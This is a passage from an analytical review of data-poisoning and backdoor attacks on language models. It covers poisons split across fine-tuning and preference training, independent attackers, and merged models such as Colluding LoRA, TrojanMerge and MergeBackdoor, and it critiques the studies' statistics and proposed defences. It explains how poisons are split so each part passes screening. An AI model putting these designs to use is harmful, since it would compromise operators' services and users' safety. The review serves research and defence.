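Estimates of an interaction are noisy because they combine the errors of four measurements. If each version answers 250 prompts and the attack succeeds on about half, each rate is uncertain by about ±6 percentage points and the interaction by about ±12. Differences between training runs add further uncertainty, and these differences were large in the pretraining experiment by Hu and colleagues.

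### A threshold can look like cooperation

Success rates near 0% or 100% can make two poisons appear to interact when neither affects the other. Suppose a model has an internal refusal score of 10 and complies with a harmful request only if the score falls below 3. If each poison subtracts 4, the model still refuses with either one alone, at a score of 6, but complies with both, at a score of 2.

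| Poison present | Refusal score | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10 | 0% |
| First only | 6 | 0% |
| Second only | 6 | 0% |
| Both | 2 | 100% |

The interaction is 100 points when measured by success rate, but $2 - 6 - 6 + 10 = 0$ when measured by refusal score. Each poison lowers the refusal score by 4 whether or not the other is present, and the jump in success rate from 0% to 100% comes entirely from the cut-off.

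If the cut-off were 7 instead of 3, each poison would succeed alone, and the four success rates would be 0%, 100%, 100% and 100%. The interaction would then be −100 points, which would suggest that the poisons interfere with each other, even though only the cut-off has changed. A success rate near 100% can barely rise when a second poison is added, and one near 0% doesn't show how much progress a poison has made towards the cut-off.

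The success rate is the right measure of harm, because users see the model's answers, not its internal score. To learn how the poisons work together, a researcher needs a measure that changes gradually, such as the probability that the model begins its answer with a refusal. A result of 0 successes in 250 tests is compatible with any true success rate up to about 1.2%, so it doesn't show whether the model was close to complying.

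### A secret split in two

In the threshold example, each poison contributes part of what is needed to reach the threshold. Two components can also be useless separately because the information needed for the harm exists only when they are combined.

Suppose an attacker wants to hide a secret bit, 0 or 1, by splitting it into two parts. The attacker picks the first part by tossing a coin, then chooses the second so that the XOR of the two parts equals the secret. XOR gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they are the same. If the secret is 1, the parts are 0 and 1 or 1 and 0, with equal probability. If the secret is 0, they are both 0 or both 1.

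Either way, each part is 0 half the time, so someone with only one part can only guess the secret, and will be right 50% of the time, the same as someone with neither. Someone with both parts can read it with certainty. If a correct reading counts as a success, the four runs have success rates of 50%, 50%, 50% and 100%, and the interaction is 50 points. An attacker could split a 100-bit secret in the same way, and a guess based on one part would then succeed about once in $10^{30}$ attempts.

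In the threshold case, a sensitive enough measurement would reveal a single poison that lowers the refusal score from 10 to 6, and doubling that poison would make it work alone. When a secret is split into random parts, no test of one part can reveal it, and more of the same part doesn't help the attacker. But some component has to combine the parts and act on the result, and a defender may be able to find that component or notice that one part is a meaningless string.

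Four success rates are often not enough to distinguish these cases, because in either case the two poisons can have a large effect together even when neither has any effect alone. Raising the dose of one poison on its own is more informative.

### Poisoned fine-tuning followed by DPO

Sanderson and colleagues nearly ran this four-run test on the post-training of a single model. They fine-tuned four models (Qwen3 1.7B, 4B and 8B, and Meta's Llama-3 8B) on 24,500 examples, 4,500 of which taught the model to refuse harmful requests. They then applied DPO or PPO.

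In the fine-tuning data, the poison replaced refusals with harmful answers to requests that contained the trigger. In the preference data, it swapped the preferred and rejected answers when the trigger was present. Most experiments used the same trigger at both stages, as a single attacker with access to both datasets would.

The team counted a success each time the final model agreed to help with one of 250 harmful requests that it had not seen in training, even if its answer contained nothing useful. They therefore also scored the answers with an unpoisoned reward model, which tends to give lower scores to answers with more harmful detail.

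These are the results for the 1.7-billion-parameter model after fine-tuning and DPO:

| Refusal examples poisoned in fine-tuning | Preference pairs poisoned in DPO | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 4% | None | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 92.8% |
| None | 2% | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 60.8% |

For the split of 0.5% and 1%, the interaction depends on how well 1% DPO poison works alone, which the paper's text gives only as less than 100%. The smaller amount is unlikely to do better than the 92.8% reached with 1.5%, so the interaction is probably at least 7 points and could be far larger.

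Sanderson and colleagues emphasise that poisoning 0.5% of the refusal examples and 1% of the preference pairs works better than what they treat as the same total, 1.5% in DPO alone. But the percentages refer to different datasets. Half a percent of the 4,500 refusal examples is about 22 examples, while 1% of the preference set would be 400 pairs if the set contained 40,000.

With those numbers, the attacker who splits the poison needs about 422 examples, compared with 600 for the attacker who uses DPO alone. The split would then save even more poison than the percentages suggest. The other split, 2% plus 0.5%, would amount to 90 examples and 200 pairs, or 290 in all. The paper describes it as a larger total budget that did worse, but by this count it would contain less poison, so a lower success rate is to be expected.

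The gap between 92.8% and 100% is 18 answers out of 250. That is too large to be explained by the choice of test prompts, but the team reports no repeated training runs, so some of it could be variation between runs. The advantage of splitting would be more convincing at doses where DPO poison alone has a moderate success rate, because 92.8% leaves little room for improvement. The split attack also reached a high success rate earlier in DPO training, which fits the idea that the fine-tuning poison gives the later poison a head start.

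How much DPO poison achieves alone depends heavily on the setup. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026), poisoning 10% of the preference pairs produced the attacker's answer 30% of the time with Pythia-2.8B and 7% with Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers started from models that someone else had fine-tuned, and trained an adapter instead of all the weights. Both models learned to prefer the attacker's answer on nearly all the poisoned training pairs, but they seldom produced such answers to new prompts. Fine-tuning poison could add much more in a setup like this, though nobody has tried the combination there.

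### Poisoned fine-tuning followed by PPO

PPO provides a clearer example of two poisons that work only together. Sanderson and colleagues poisoned 2% of the refusal examples in fine-tuning and 5% of the preference pairs used to train the reward model. They also used those pairs for PPO itself. The success rate stayed near zero with either poison alone but rose sharply with both in the two larger Qwen models and in Llama. In the four-run test, the interaction is nearly as large as the success rate with both poisons.

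*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) had already shown that poisoning as little as 0.5% of the annotations could corrupt the reward model, but that the attack needed much higher and probably impractical rates to survive PPO.

This is probably because PPO can reinforce only the answers that the model produces during training. Suppose training includes 2,000 harmful requests with the trigger. If a cleanly fine-tuned model complies with one in a thousand, it produces about two harmful answers for the poisoned reward model to reward. If a model with a working backdoor complies with 90%, it produces about 1,800. DPO's training pairs already contain the harmful answers, which would explain why DPO poison can succeed alone.

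The penalty for drifting away from the fine-tuned model probably helps as well, because it makes PPO less likely to remove a backdoor already in that model. The signal from a clean reward model is still strong enough to suppress the backdoor, but the signal from a poisoned one isn't.

This account doesn't explain why the combined attack failed on the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model's answers with and without the trigger were almost indistinguishable even when 10% of the preference pairs were poisoned, although the same model was easy to attack through DPO. Sanderson and colleagues suggest that the attack works only above some level of model capacity. That is possible, but their evidence comes from one small model, and they don't show whether the language model, the reward model or the PPO training prevented the attack from working.

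An attacker can't add the second poison to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, because this training uses no annotator preferences that could be swapped. These experiments don't test whether such training would suppress a backdoor from fine-tuning.

### A clean stage in the middle

The team also ran all three stages in sequence (fine-tuning, DPO, then PPO), with 5% of the reward model's training data poisoned each time. When the fine-tuning data were poisoned but the DPO data were clean, DPO largely suppressed the backdoor, and the poisoned reward model did not restore it. When the DPO data were poisoned, the backdoor persisted into PPO, whether or not the fine-tuning data were also poisoned. Llama and the 8-billion-parameter Qwen model showed the same pattern.

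This result weakens the claim that clean preference tuning only deactivates a backdoor. Sanderson and colleagues base that claim mainly on the two-stage experiments, in which poisoned preference data led to a high success rate. But in those experiments the backdoor was still active when preference tuning began, and the poisoned data kept the training from removing it, so no dormant backdoor had to be revived. Only the three-stage experiment tested revival directly, by putting a clean stage before the poisoned one, and the poisoned stage failed to revive the backdoor.

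The backdoor might still have been present but dormant. PPO would have had trouble reviving it if the model no longer produced any harmful answers to reward. A poisoned DPO stage might have succeeded, because its training data includes those answers. Running clean DPO first and poisoned DPO afterwards would test this. The evidence suggests that one clean stage between two poisoned ones can prevent the combined effect, at least in this order. Testing every combination of three components takes eight runs, and the team reported three.

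### "Additive" and "complementary"

Sanderson and colleagues call fine-tuning and DPO poison additive, and fine-tuning and PPO poison complementary. By "additive" they mean that each poison raises the success rate and that dividing the budget between them helps. In statistics, "additive" means that the effects don't interact, and their DPO results don't fit that meaning. Fine-tuning poison followed by clean DPO had a success rate of 0%, so if the effects were additive, combining it with poisoned DPO data would make no difference, but they report that it did.

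The effects may still be additive on a hidden scale, like the refusal score in the threshold example. Fine-tuning poison could move the model towards complying, but not far enough to change the success rate, and DPO poison could then move it past the cut-off.

"Complementary" is a fair description of the PPO results, because the attack needs both poisons. However, the fine-tuning poison has a visible effect on its own before preference tuning, when the model complies with most triggered requests. Rando and Tramèr's results imply that reward-model poison can also succeed alone if there is enough of it. Together, these findings suggest that the poisons' effects add up until they cross a threshold, rather than each poison being useless without the other.

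The team's reward scores do not rule out a simple threshold, even though such scores can change gradually and, in Llama, those of triggered and ordinary answers separated only when both poisons were present. The unpoisoned reward model scores only the finished answer, so a refusal gets much the same score whether the poisoned model was far from complying or very close to it. The success rate has the same limitation. A better test would measure how likely the poisoned model was to refuse, before it settled on an answer.

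Sanderson and colleagues also coin the term "single-attacker illusion" for the mistaken impression that attackers are harmless because each looks harmless alone. The term fits the PPO results well but is too strong for the DPO results, where an attacker who poisoned only 1.5% of the preference pairs succeeded more than 90% of the time. Testing that model with the trigger would have revealed a serious problem.

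### One planner or independent attackers

All the strong results above come from a single attacker who uses the same trigger at both stages. Two attackers who don't know about each other would hardly ever choose the same trigger sentence.

Sanderson and colleagues therefore also trained Llama with a different trigger at each stage, poisoning 1% of the refusal examples and 1% of the DPO pairs. They scored the answers to 100 requests for each combination of triggers, with lower scores for more harmful answers. The mean was 1.14 without a trigger, 0.44 with the fine-tuning trigger and −5.23 with the DPO trigger. When a request contained both triggers, the scores closely matched those for the DPO trigger alone, so the earlier fine-tuning poison added almost nothing.

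In the PPO version, with 3% reward-model poison, the fine-tuning trigger had no measurable effect and the PPO trigger had almost none. This fits the explanation based on PPO's own answers. A fine-tuning backdoor produces harmful answers to requests with its own trigger, so a reward model that gives high scores to harm after a different phrase does not reinforce them. However, the doses were also lower than in the successful PPO attack, so the change of trigger may not be the only reason the attack failed.

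These experiments varied which triggers appeared in the request, but the model always contained both poisons, so this wasn't the four-run test. To learn whether one attacker's poison helps or hinders another's, the team would also have had to train models with only one of the two poisons and compare the results.

Researchers have more directly studied the case where independent attackers all poison the same dataset. In *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) planted three unrelated triggers in models with 2 to 3 billion parameters, first separately and then together. The triggers were pairs of names, such as "James Bond" and "Paris France", and they made the models misclassify texts. Each trigger worked about as well alongside the others as it did alone, with success rates differing by less than two percentage points.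 In Llama 3.2-3B, for example, "James Bond" had a success rate of 89.45% alone and 88.21% with the others.

Similar triggers reinforced one another. In a Llama model poisoned with only the trigger "James Bond", the word "James" alone had a success rate of 42.7%. When Sivapiromrat and colleagues added triggers that the model represents in nearly the same way, such as "Jim Bar", the rate rose to 70.9%. Adding less similar triggers left it at 43.0%, so the increase came from the similarity and not from the extra poison. For comparison, the models misclassified roughly 20% of texts with a name that was not a trigger.

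Other experiments found that independent attackers can greatly reduce each other's success. In *Widen The Backdoor To Let More Attackers In*, Datta, Martinovic and colleagues (2021) had several attackers poison the training data of an image classifier, each using a different random trigger pattern. On handwritten digits, one attacker alone succeeded 95.3% of the time. With two attackers, the rates were 55.0% and 51.1%, and with five they were all below 14%.

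Part of that drop is due to the design. The attackers together always supplied 60% of the data, in equal shares, so adding a second attacker halved the first one's contribution. A proper four-run test would have kept that contribution constant. Dilution doesn't seem to explain the whole drop, because when all five attackers raised their poison rates from 20% to 90%, they did even worse, at about 3% each. But Datta and colleagues used the same setting to control the size and density of the trigger patterns, so those changed along with the amount of poison.

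Groups with no malicious intent can also reduce each other's success. Karan, Karahalios and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives*, studied people who change their own data to influence an algorithm. In one experiment, two groups each added a signal to their résumés and changed the job labels, so that a language model would assign any résumé with the signal to the job they wanted. A group that succeeded nearly 100% of the time alone could drop to nearly 25% when the other group acted at the same time. Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives*, derived bounds on each group's success that depend on the groups' sizes and how well their goals align.

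The toy model of the summariser suggests why the results vary so much. Unrelated triggers act through different weights, so the poisons don't affect each other. Similar triggers share some weights. If both attackers want the same behaviour, their examples push those shared weights in the same direction, but if they want different behaviours, their examples work against each other. The toy model doesn't explain the drop among attackers with unrelated patterns in the image experiment.

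*Shortcuts Everywhere and Nowhere* (2024), a study of image classifiers, distinguishes independent attackers, who poison different examples, from colluding attackers, who poison the same examples. It tests up to ten independent attackers at once. The distinction matters for language models because a single planner can choose matching triggers for the poisons, how much of each to use, and the training stage where each will have the most effect.

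It tests up to ten independent attackers at once. Its distinction matters for language models because a single planner can choose matching triggers, suitable doses and the stages where each poison will have the most effect.

Independent attackers can still end up with the same trigger if it is a subject rather than a secret phrase. Two campaigns promoting the same politician would both attach their poison to the politician's name, so their examples would add up even if neither knew about the other. A rival campaign's examples about the same politician would counteract both.

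### From one model to several

In the experiments on successive training stages, both poisons change the same weights. The second stage starts from the weights the first produced, and with PPO this seems to be why the combination works. Models that only exchange messages don't build on each other's weights, so a backdoor in one can contribute to a combined harm only through the text that passes between them.

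A merged model has a single set of weights, but each attacker trains a separate copy before the merge, so neither poison builds on a model that already contains the other. The success of poisoning fine-tuning and then the reward model therefore doesn't predict what happens when someone averages two poisoned models.

The threshold example carries over more easily because it only requires that contributions are added up before a decision. Suppose a bank rejects a payment when two models' risk scores total more than 10, and a fraudulent payment normally gets 8 from each. If poisoning lowers one model's score to 4, the total is 12 and the bank still rejects the payment. If poisoning lowers both scores to 4, the total is 8 and the payment goes through, even though the models share no weights and exchange no messages. Whether real poisoned models would combine like this depends on how the system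 uses their outputs, so testing this requires repeating the four runs on that system.

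## Can safe-looking models become harmful when their weights are merged?

Merging combines the changes from several models into a single set of weights, where they can affect each other directly. One badly poisoned parent model may pass its backdoor on to the merged model. Several parents that each pass their tests may also produce a merged model that fails them. *From Purity to Peril* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares one bad parent to sewage in beer, and harmless parents that react with each other to Mentos in Coke. Only the reaction between harmless parents is a combined harm, but the case of one bad parent shows what a poison has to withstand in a merge.

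### The arithmetic of merging

Merging normally requires models that developers fine-tuned from the same base model. If $\theta_{\text{base}}$ stands for the base model's weights and $\theta_i$ for those of the $i$-th fine-tuned model, the merged weights are

$$\theta_{\text{merged}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \sum_i \lambda_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_{\text{base}}).$$

The difference in brackets is what fine-tuning changed, and $\lambda_i$ sets how much of that change goes into the merged model. Averaging $n$ models means setting every $\lambda_i$ to $1/n$. Task arithmetic, another common method, often sets every $\lambda_i$ to 0.3.

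Suppose a connection has strength 0.2 in the base model, 0.6 in one parent and 0.1 in the other. The parents differ from the base model by 0.4 and −0.1, so averaging gives $0.2 + 0.2 - 0.05 = 0.35$, and task arithmetic with a scaling factor of 0.3 gives $0.2 + 0.12 - 0.03 = 0.29$. An adapter is already a difference of this kind, so a user can merge two adapters by adding both to the base model.

*BadMerging* (Zhang, Chi and colleagues, 2024) expresses the main merging methods in this general form. The methods differ in how they choose $\lambda_i$ and in how they modify the weight changes before combining them. TIES discards the smallest changes and settles conflicts where one parent raised a weight and another lowered it. DARE drops a random share of the changes and enlarges the rest to compensate.

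Averaging two models' weights may not average their behaviour. In the toy summariser, the log-odds of praise were $b + wt$, with $b = -2$. In the relevant summaries, a parent with $w = 10$ praises Tarnwick Mills nearly 100% of the time and a clean parent does so 12% of the time, an average of 56%. Averaging their weights gives $w = 5$, and the merged model praises the company 95% of the time.

A weaker backdoor and a smaller $\lambda$ give the opposite result. A parent with $w = 3.8$ has a success rate of 86%. If a merge keeps 0.3 of the parent's change ($\lambda = 0.3$), $w$ falls to 1.14 and the success rate falls to 30%. If both models always gave their most probable answer, the poisoned parent would always praise the company and the merged model never would.

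Two parents can also produce something that neither has even in part, because a network's layers multiply one another's effects. Imagine a signal that passes through weights $u$ and $v$ in successive layers, so that its final strength is $uv$. If fine-tuning changes them by $\Delta u$ and $\Delta v$, the strength becomes

$$(u+\Delta u)(v+\Delta v) = uv + v\,\Delta u + u\,\Delta v + \Delta u\,\Delta v.$$

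Suppose $u$ and $v$ are both 0 in the base model. One parent changes $u$ to 1, and the other changes $v$ to 1. The signal is 0 in each parent, but 1 in a merged model that adds both changes and 0.25 in one that averages the parents. The last term in the formula appears only when both changes are present. Unlike the earlier threshold example, this interaction does not depend on a cut-off.

### One bad parent

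Merging dilutes many ordinary backdoors so much that they mostly stop working. Zhang, Chi and colleagues tested existing backdoors on image classifiers built on CLIP-like models, which match pictures to text. The backdoors succeeded nearly 100% of the time before merging and less than 20% afterwards, because merging had scaled down the planted weight changes. In *Merge Hijacking*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that a standard backdoor in Llama-3-8B produced the attacker's chosen word for every triggered input before merging and for none afterwards.

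An attacker can prepare for this dilution. Zhang, Chi and colleagues use a trigger image that already pushes a clean model towards the wrong class, and they train the bad parent so that the trigger works whether the merge keeps much or little of the parent's weight changes. This raised the attack's success rate to over 90%. The bad parent doesn't need to share a task with its target; in their example, a bad classifier for everyday objects causes the merged model to classify a speed-limit sign as a stop sign.

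Yuan and colleagues instead make the planted change larger, much as in the toy parent with $w = 10$. Their backdoor in Llama-3-8B still had a 100% success rate after they merged the model with two clean ones by task arithmetic. With three other merging methods, the success rate stayed above 91%, and accuracy on ordinary inputs was at most 3.4 points lower than in a clean merge.

Enlarging the change without other precautions makes the attack easy to detect. Yuan and colleagues also tested LoBAM, an older method developed for image models, with the change enlarged 3.5 times. It also reached 100% after merging, but the malicious parent model scored 0% on its intended task, so anyone who tested it before merging would have rejected it.

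Yuan and colleagues merged two malicious parent models with different triggers and outputs, and report that both attacks kept working. The merged model had two independent backdoors, which fits the earlier finding by Sivapiromrat and colleagues that unrelated triggers barely affect one another.

These backdoors mostly produced one fixed word on classification tasks. According to *RogueMerge* (2026), earlier merging attacks fail on models that write longer text, partly because small errors accumulate from one token to the next. Its own attack needs only one malicious contributor, who does not need to know how the victim will merge the models.

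### Two adapters that are harmful only together

*Colluding LoRA* (Ding, 2026) gives the clearest example of harmless-looking parts that combine to cause harm. Ding designed pairs of adapters so that the model would keep refusing harmful requests with either one loaded alone, but comply when both were loaded. Each adapter also had to be useful, so that people would want to download it. The attack needs no trigger in the prompt, because loading both adapters sets it off.

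One adapter taught the model a Shakespearean style and the other improved its mathematics. Ding tested them on AdvBench and HarmBench, two public collections of harmful requests, and scored the answers with two classifiers, LlamaGuard 3 and HarmBench's own. The table shows the share of Qwen2.5-7B's answers that each classifier labelled harmful.

| Adapters loaded | AdvBench, LlamaGuard 3 | AdvBench, HarmBench classifier | HarmBench, LlamaGuard 3 | HarmBench, HarmBench classifier |
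|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 31.5% | 11.5% |
| Style only | 0% | 0% | 34.6% | 10.5% |
| Mathematics only | 0% | 0% | 19.8% | 4.0% |
| Both | 100% | 91.1% | 95.3% | 68.6% |

This is a complete four-run test. Depending on the judge, the interaction is 100 or 91.1 points on AdvBench and 72.4 or 65.6 points on HarmBench. Even combined, the judges' errors seem unlikely to explain interactions this large.

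Ding trained the adapters on AdvBench requests that were not in the test set, so the HarmBench figures are a better guide to how far the effect generalises. The AdvBench test set also appears to be small, because every AdvBench rate Ding reports, for all three models, is a multiple of 1/56. If the set had 56 requests, a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5%.

Llama3-8B and Gemma2-2B showed the same pattern. Under the stricter HarmBench classifier, Llama's rate of harmful responses on HarmBench was 5.6% with no adapter, 0.9% and 1.6% with each adapter alone, and 60.5% with both. Gemma's rose from 3.1% to 47.8%. Combining the adapters didn't noticeably damage the models in other ways. Llama scored 67.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, without adapters and 67.4% with both.

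Ding combined each colluding adapter with an unrelated coding adapter to test whether any merge would have this effect. Ding doesn't name the model used, but the starting rate of 5.6% matches Llama3-8B on HarmBench.

| Adapters loaded | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| None | 5.6% |
| Coding | 16.0% |
| Coding and style | 16.4% |
| Coding and mathematics | 4.3% |

Neither mixed pair came close to 60.5%, so the colluding adapters do seem to need each other. But one coding adapter is a weak control, and testing several unrelated adapters would have been more convincing.

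The honest coding adapter almost tripled the rate of harmful answers, while each colluding adapter alone lowered it. Someone who screened the three adapters individually and rejected the least safe would throw out the honest one and keep both colluding ones. PEFTGuard, which inspects adapters' weights for signs of poisoning, also classified both colluding adapters as benign, though its training data contained no attacks of this type.

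Ding's measurements inside the model suggest that the adapters are not completely harmless alone. Ding gradually added each adapter to Llama and measured the probabilities of a harmful answer and of a refusal. With one adapter, refusals stayed about as probable as in the unmodified model, but harmful answers became more probable. With both, refusals became much less probable.

The probability of harmful text had therefore risen somewhat even though the success rate was 0%, as in the threshold example. A screener might be able to detect this rise by measuring that probability instead of counting refusals. But a benign adapter, such as the coding one, might cause the same rise, and Ding doesn't report whether it does.

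Splitting the attack between two adapters did not weaken it on Llama. A single adapter that Ding trained openly for harm succeeded 52.5% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the pair. Sets of three and four adapters reached about 65%, while the individual adapters averaged 0.6% and 0.5% respectively. The larger sets add very little, and the attacker has to persuade the user to install every adapter.

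### Two tampered models

*When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to whole models. Its attack, TrojanMerge, alters two existing models from the same family with the aim that each still refuses harmful requests but a model made by averaging their weights does not.

Their design relies on cancellation. Let $D$ be a change to the weights that would weaken a model's refusals. Two changes that average to $D$ can always be written as $D + R$ and $D - R$, where $R$ acts as a mask. Each parent contains the harmful change along with a mask that is supposed to hide it, and merging the parents in equal parts removes the mask. If the user gives one parent a share $x$ and the other $1-x$, the result is

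$$x(D+R) + (1-x)(D-R) = D + (2x-1)R.$$

A fifth of the mask remains at $x = 0.6$, and four fifths remain at $x = 0.9$. This fits Li and colleagues' results for Mistral, where the merged model gave harmful answers to 84.8% of requests at a share of 0.6 but to 46.9% at 0.9.

The main results come from the 520 requests in AdvBench. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers before and after tampering.

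| Model family | Parent 1 | Parent 2 | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 3.1 → 26.3 | 8.1 → 29.0 | 1.9 → 71.9 |
| Llama 3 | 1.0 → 23.3 | 1.9 → 3.1 | 3.1 → 81.0 |
| Mistral | 25.0 → 23.1 | 21.9 → 26.2 | 24.0 → 85.4 |

In Li and colleagues' own table, three of the six tampered parents are not comparable in safety to the originals, although the paper describes them that way. The first Llama 2 parent went from about 16 harmful answers to 137, and the first Llama 3 parent from about 5 to 121. Both parents stayed close to their starting rates only in the Mistral family, where the models already answered more than a fifth of the harmful requests before tampering.

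The Mistral parents' MMLU scores also fell, from 64.1% to 48.1% and 49.7%, a large loss for models that are supposed to look normal. So in each of the three families, a comparison with the original models would have exposed at least one parent. An attacker could avoid that comparison by presenting the parents as new models, but a Llama 2 chat model that answers a quarter of AdvBench's harmful prompts would still look unusual.

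A random mask $R$ could hide $D$ very well but would ruin the model, while a mask that leaves the model usable may hide $D$ only partly.

The merged models were nevertheless far more harmful than either parent, so combining them did add harm. It is hard to tell how much, because the team doesn't report two of the four merges needed for a full test, those that pair one tampered parent with one clean one. A single tampered parent could still be causing much of the harm.

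The headline rates also depend on how the user merges the models. Unless Li and colleagues specify the merge settings, they used a search to find the ones that produced the most harmful answers. The attack was strongest when the merge applied the parents' changes in full. When the merge applied 40% or less of those changes, the attack had little effect, and Llama 3's rate was 20%.

The attack also worked with other merging methods. Averaged over the three model families, 79.1% of answers were harmful with TIES, 77.1% with DARE and 73.6% with KnOTS. But when DARE dropped 80% of the weight changes, only 14.2% of Llama 3's answers were harmful.

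Li and colleagues also tried a safety-aware merging method, which uses examples of safe behaviour to choose each parent model's share of the merge. It gave one parent nearly the entire share. They count this as a failure of the defence because the user does not get a balanced merge. But such a merge should behave much like that one parent, and their results show the attack weakening as the shares become more unequal. So the user loses the benefit of merging but should avoid most of the harm.

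### A backdoor that appears after merging

In the attacks by Ding and by Li and colleagues, the merged model complies with any harmful request. Wang and colleagues built a merged model that misbehaves only when its input contains a trigger. Their method, MergeBackdoor, trains the parent models so that the trigger takes effect only after they are merged.

The tests covered an image classifier, BERT (an older text model) and two language models (Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B), using 12 datasets and four merging methods. An attack succeeded when the model gave the attacker's chosen label to an input with the trigger. Before merging, the success rates of all the parent models were at the level of random guessing. The merged models' success rates were close to 100%.

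A random guess matches the attacker's label 10% of the time when there are ten possible labels, and half the time when there are two, as in the sentiment datasets. A parent model with a 50% attack success rate on a two-label dataset therefore shows no sign of a backdoor, but that rate leaves less room for merging to increase it.

Wang and colleagues report that the parent and merged models were about as accurate on ordinary inputs as normally trained models. The backdoor still worked when they added other models to the merge. Detectors found nothing wrong with the parent models before merging.

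The parent models here were more clearly harmless than TrojanMerge's, which were often visibly less safe. But the result is narrower, because choosing a label is a much simpler behaviour than writing a detailed answer to a harmful request.

### Losing safety by accident

Merging can weaken a model's refusals even when nobody intends it, so a harmful merged model is not proof of an attack. According to Li and colleagues, a 2024 paper by Hammoud and colleagues showed this effect. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) also warns that merged models may behave unsafely in ways the original models did not.

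The clean merges in the TrojanMerge experiment suggest that the accidental effect of merging on safety can be small. The merged Llama 2 model gave harmful answers less often than either of its parents. The merged Llama 3 model gave them slightly more often, at 3.1% compared with 1.0% and 1.9% for its parents. The merged Mistral model's rate fell between those of its parents. Each merged model's rate differed from its parents' average by less than four percentage points.

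Merging reduces safety more when one of the models never had safety training. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) describes merging instruction-trained versions of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B with their respective base models. As the base model's share rose, safety scores on a test of toxic language fell to about the base model's level, between 43% and 60%. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge hardly changed.

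The paper argues that a merge of this kind is inherently at least as safe as the base model. The measurements for these two models are consistent with that, but the merging formula doesn't guarantee it. If the merged model's behaviour isn't an average of its parents' behaviour, it doesn't have to fall between theirs.

Merging can also accidentally make a model too cautious. In *AlignMerge* (2025), simple merges of a safety-trained model and a specialist model sometimes refused harmless questions about basic medical triage. On other prompts, they drifted towards toxic answers.

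Ordinary fine-tuning, without a merge of two fine-tuned parts, was enough for Ding's coding adapter to raise the rate of harmful answers by about 10 percentage points. The designed attacks raised it by between 45 and 100 points. A small decline in safety after a merge is therefore weak evidence of poisoning. But if two safety-trained models refused nearly all harmful requests and their merge complied with 80% of them, that would be hard to explain as an accident.

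### How many combinations are there?

A site that hosts adapters can test each one when someone uploads it. Ding points out that this leaves the combinations unchecked, and takes a site with 10,000 adapters as an example. The number of pairs is

$$\binom{10{,}000}{2} = \frac{10{,}000 \times 9{,}999}{2} = 49{,}995{,}000.$$

There are about 167 billion sets of three, and the number of possible sets of any size has more than 3,000 digits.

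Suppose one test takes a minute on one graphics processor. Testing all 10,000 adapters individually would take about a week. Testing every pair would take 95 years on one processor, or about five weeks on 1,000 processors, which a large company could afford. Testing every set of three would take more than 300 years even on 1,000 processors.

Testing every pair is therefore possible with enough resources, but testing every larger set is not. Ding's attack works with three adapters as well as with two, so an attacker could respond to pairwise testing by using three. Each test would also cover only one way of merging, and TrojanMerge shows that the result can depend heavily on the merge settings.

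Many of these combinations would never occur, however, because adapters for different base models generally can't be merged. If the 10,000 adapters were evenly divided among 20 base models, the number of usable pairs would fall to about 2.5 million. The site could also test only the combinations that people download together or that are recommended in a model's description.

### Would this work outside the laboratory?

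In all three attacks, one team designed the parts to fit each other. Ding trained both adapters together, Li and colleagues calculated the two changes jointly, and Wang and colleagues trained the parents with a simulated merge. These attacks therefore don't suggest that two strangers who each upload a poisoned adapter would produce a combined harm. Ding's control merges suggest they would not, since a colluding adapter had no special effect when merged with an unrelated one.

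The attacker then needs somebody to combine the right adapters. A user who picked two of 10,000 adapters at random would have about a 1 in 50 million chance of choosing a particular pair. Ding suggests that an attacker could offer the adapters as a matching set, or recommend one in the other's description. That is plausible, since people do follow such recommendations, but it also links the two adapters and gives an investigator a place to start. Ding did not release any of the adapters, so the experiments don't show how many users would combine them.

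An attacker who wants a model that complies with harmful requests can fine-tune an open one directly. Spreading the harm across parts that look safe on their own makes sense only if the attacker wants to compromise a service that someone else runs, and if that operator checks the parts before using them. If the operator doesn't check, a single harmful adapter would be enough.

Testing the merged model would expose both Colluding LoRA and TrojanMerge, because both attacks make it answer plain harmful requests. At Llama's rate of 60.5%, five independent requests would produce at least one harmful answer 99% of the time. The operator only has to test the pair in use, not the other 49,994,999.

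MergeBackdoor is harder to catch by testing the merged model. Wang and colleagues recommend this check, but their merged model misbehaves only after a trigger, so a tester who doesn't know the trigger has the same difficulty as with any other backdoored model. Inspecting the parent models before merging doesn't help, because the backdoor isn't active in any of them.

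## Can poisoned models that only exchange text cause a harm together?

When models exchange only text, a poisoned model can affect another only through what it writes. Its text might give the other model slanted information or trigger a backdoor in that model.

It is still unknown whether two separately poisoned models can produce a combined harm in this way. To find out, researchers would have to apply the four-run test to such a pair. The preprints on attacks against groups of agents include no such experiment, though one may exist elsewhere. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) does list the danger as a threat, because a system built from several fine-tuned specialist models could contain a different backdoor in each.

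### Adding up small biases

Suppose a bank passes loan applications through three models. The first summarises the applicant's finances, the second assesses the risk and the third decides whether to approve the loan. Suppose also that attackers have poisoned all three to favour applicants from one town, and that each poisoning raises those applicants' log-odds of approval by 0.5.

For a borderline applicant, the chance of approval after $n$ poisoned models is

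$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-0.5n}}.$$

The chance rises from 50% to 62% after one model, 73% after two and 82% after all three. An applicant who started with a 5% chance would end with 19%.

The poisons' effects add up here, but they hardly interact, so each poison contributes about as much as it would alone. In a four-run test of two of these models, the approval rates would be 50%, 62%, 62% and 73%, which gives an interaction of about −1 point. A bank that checks its models one at a time can still miss the combined bias. If it tolerates a bias of up to 15 points in any one model, all three models pass, even though the pipeline as a whole has a bias of 32 points.

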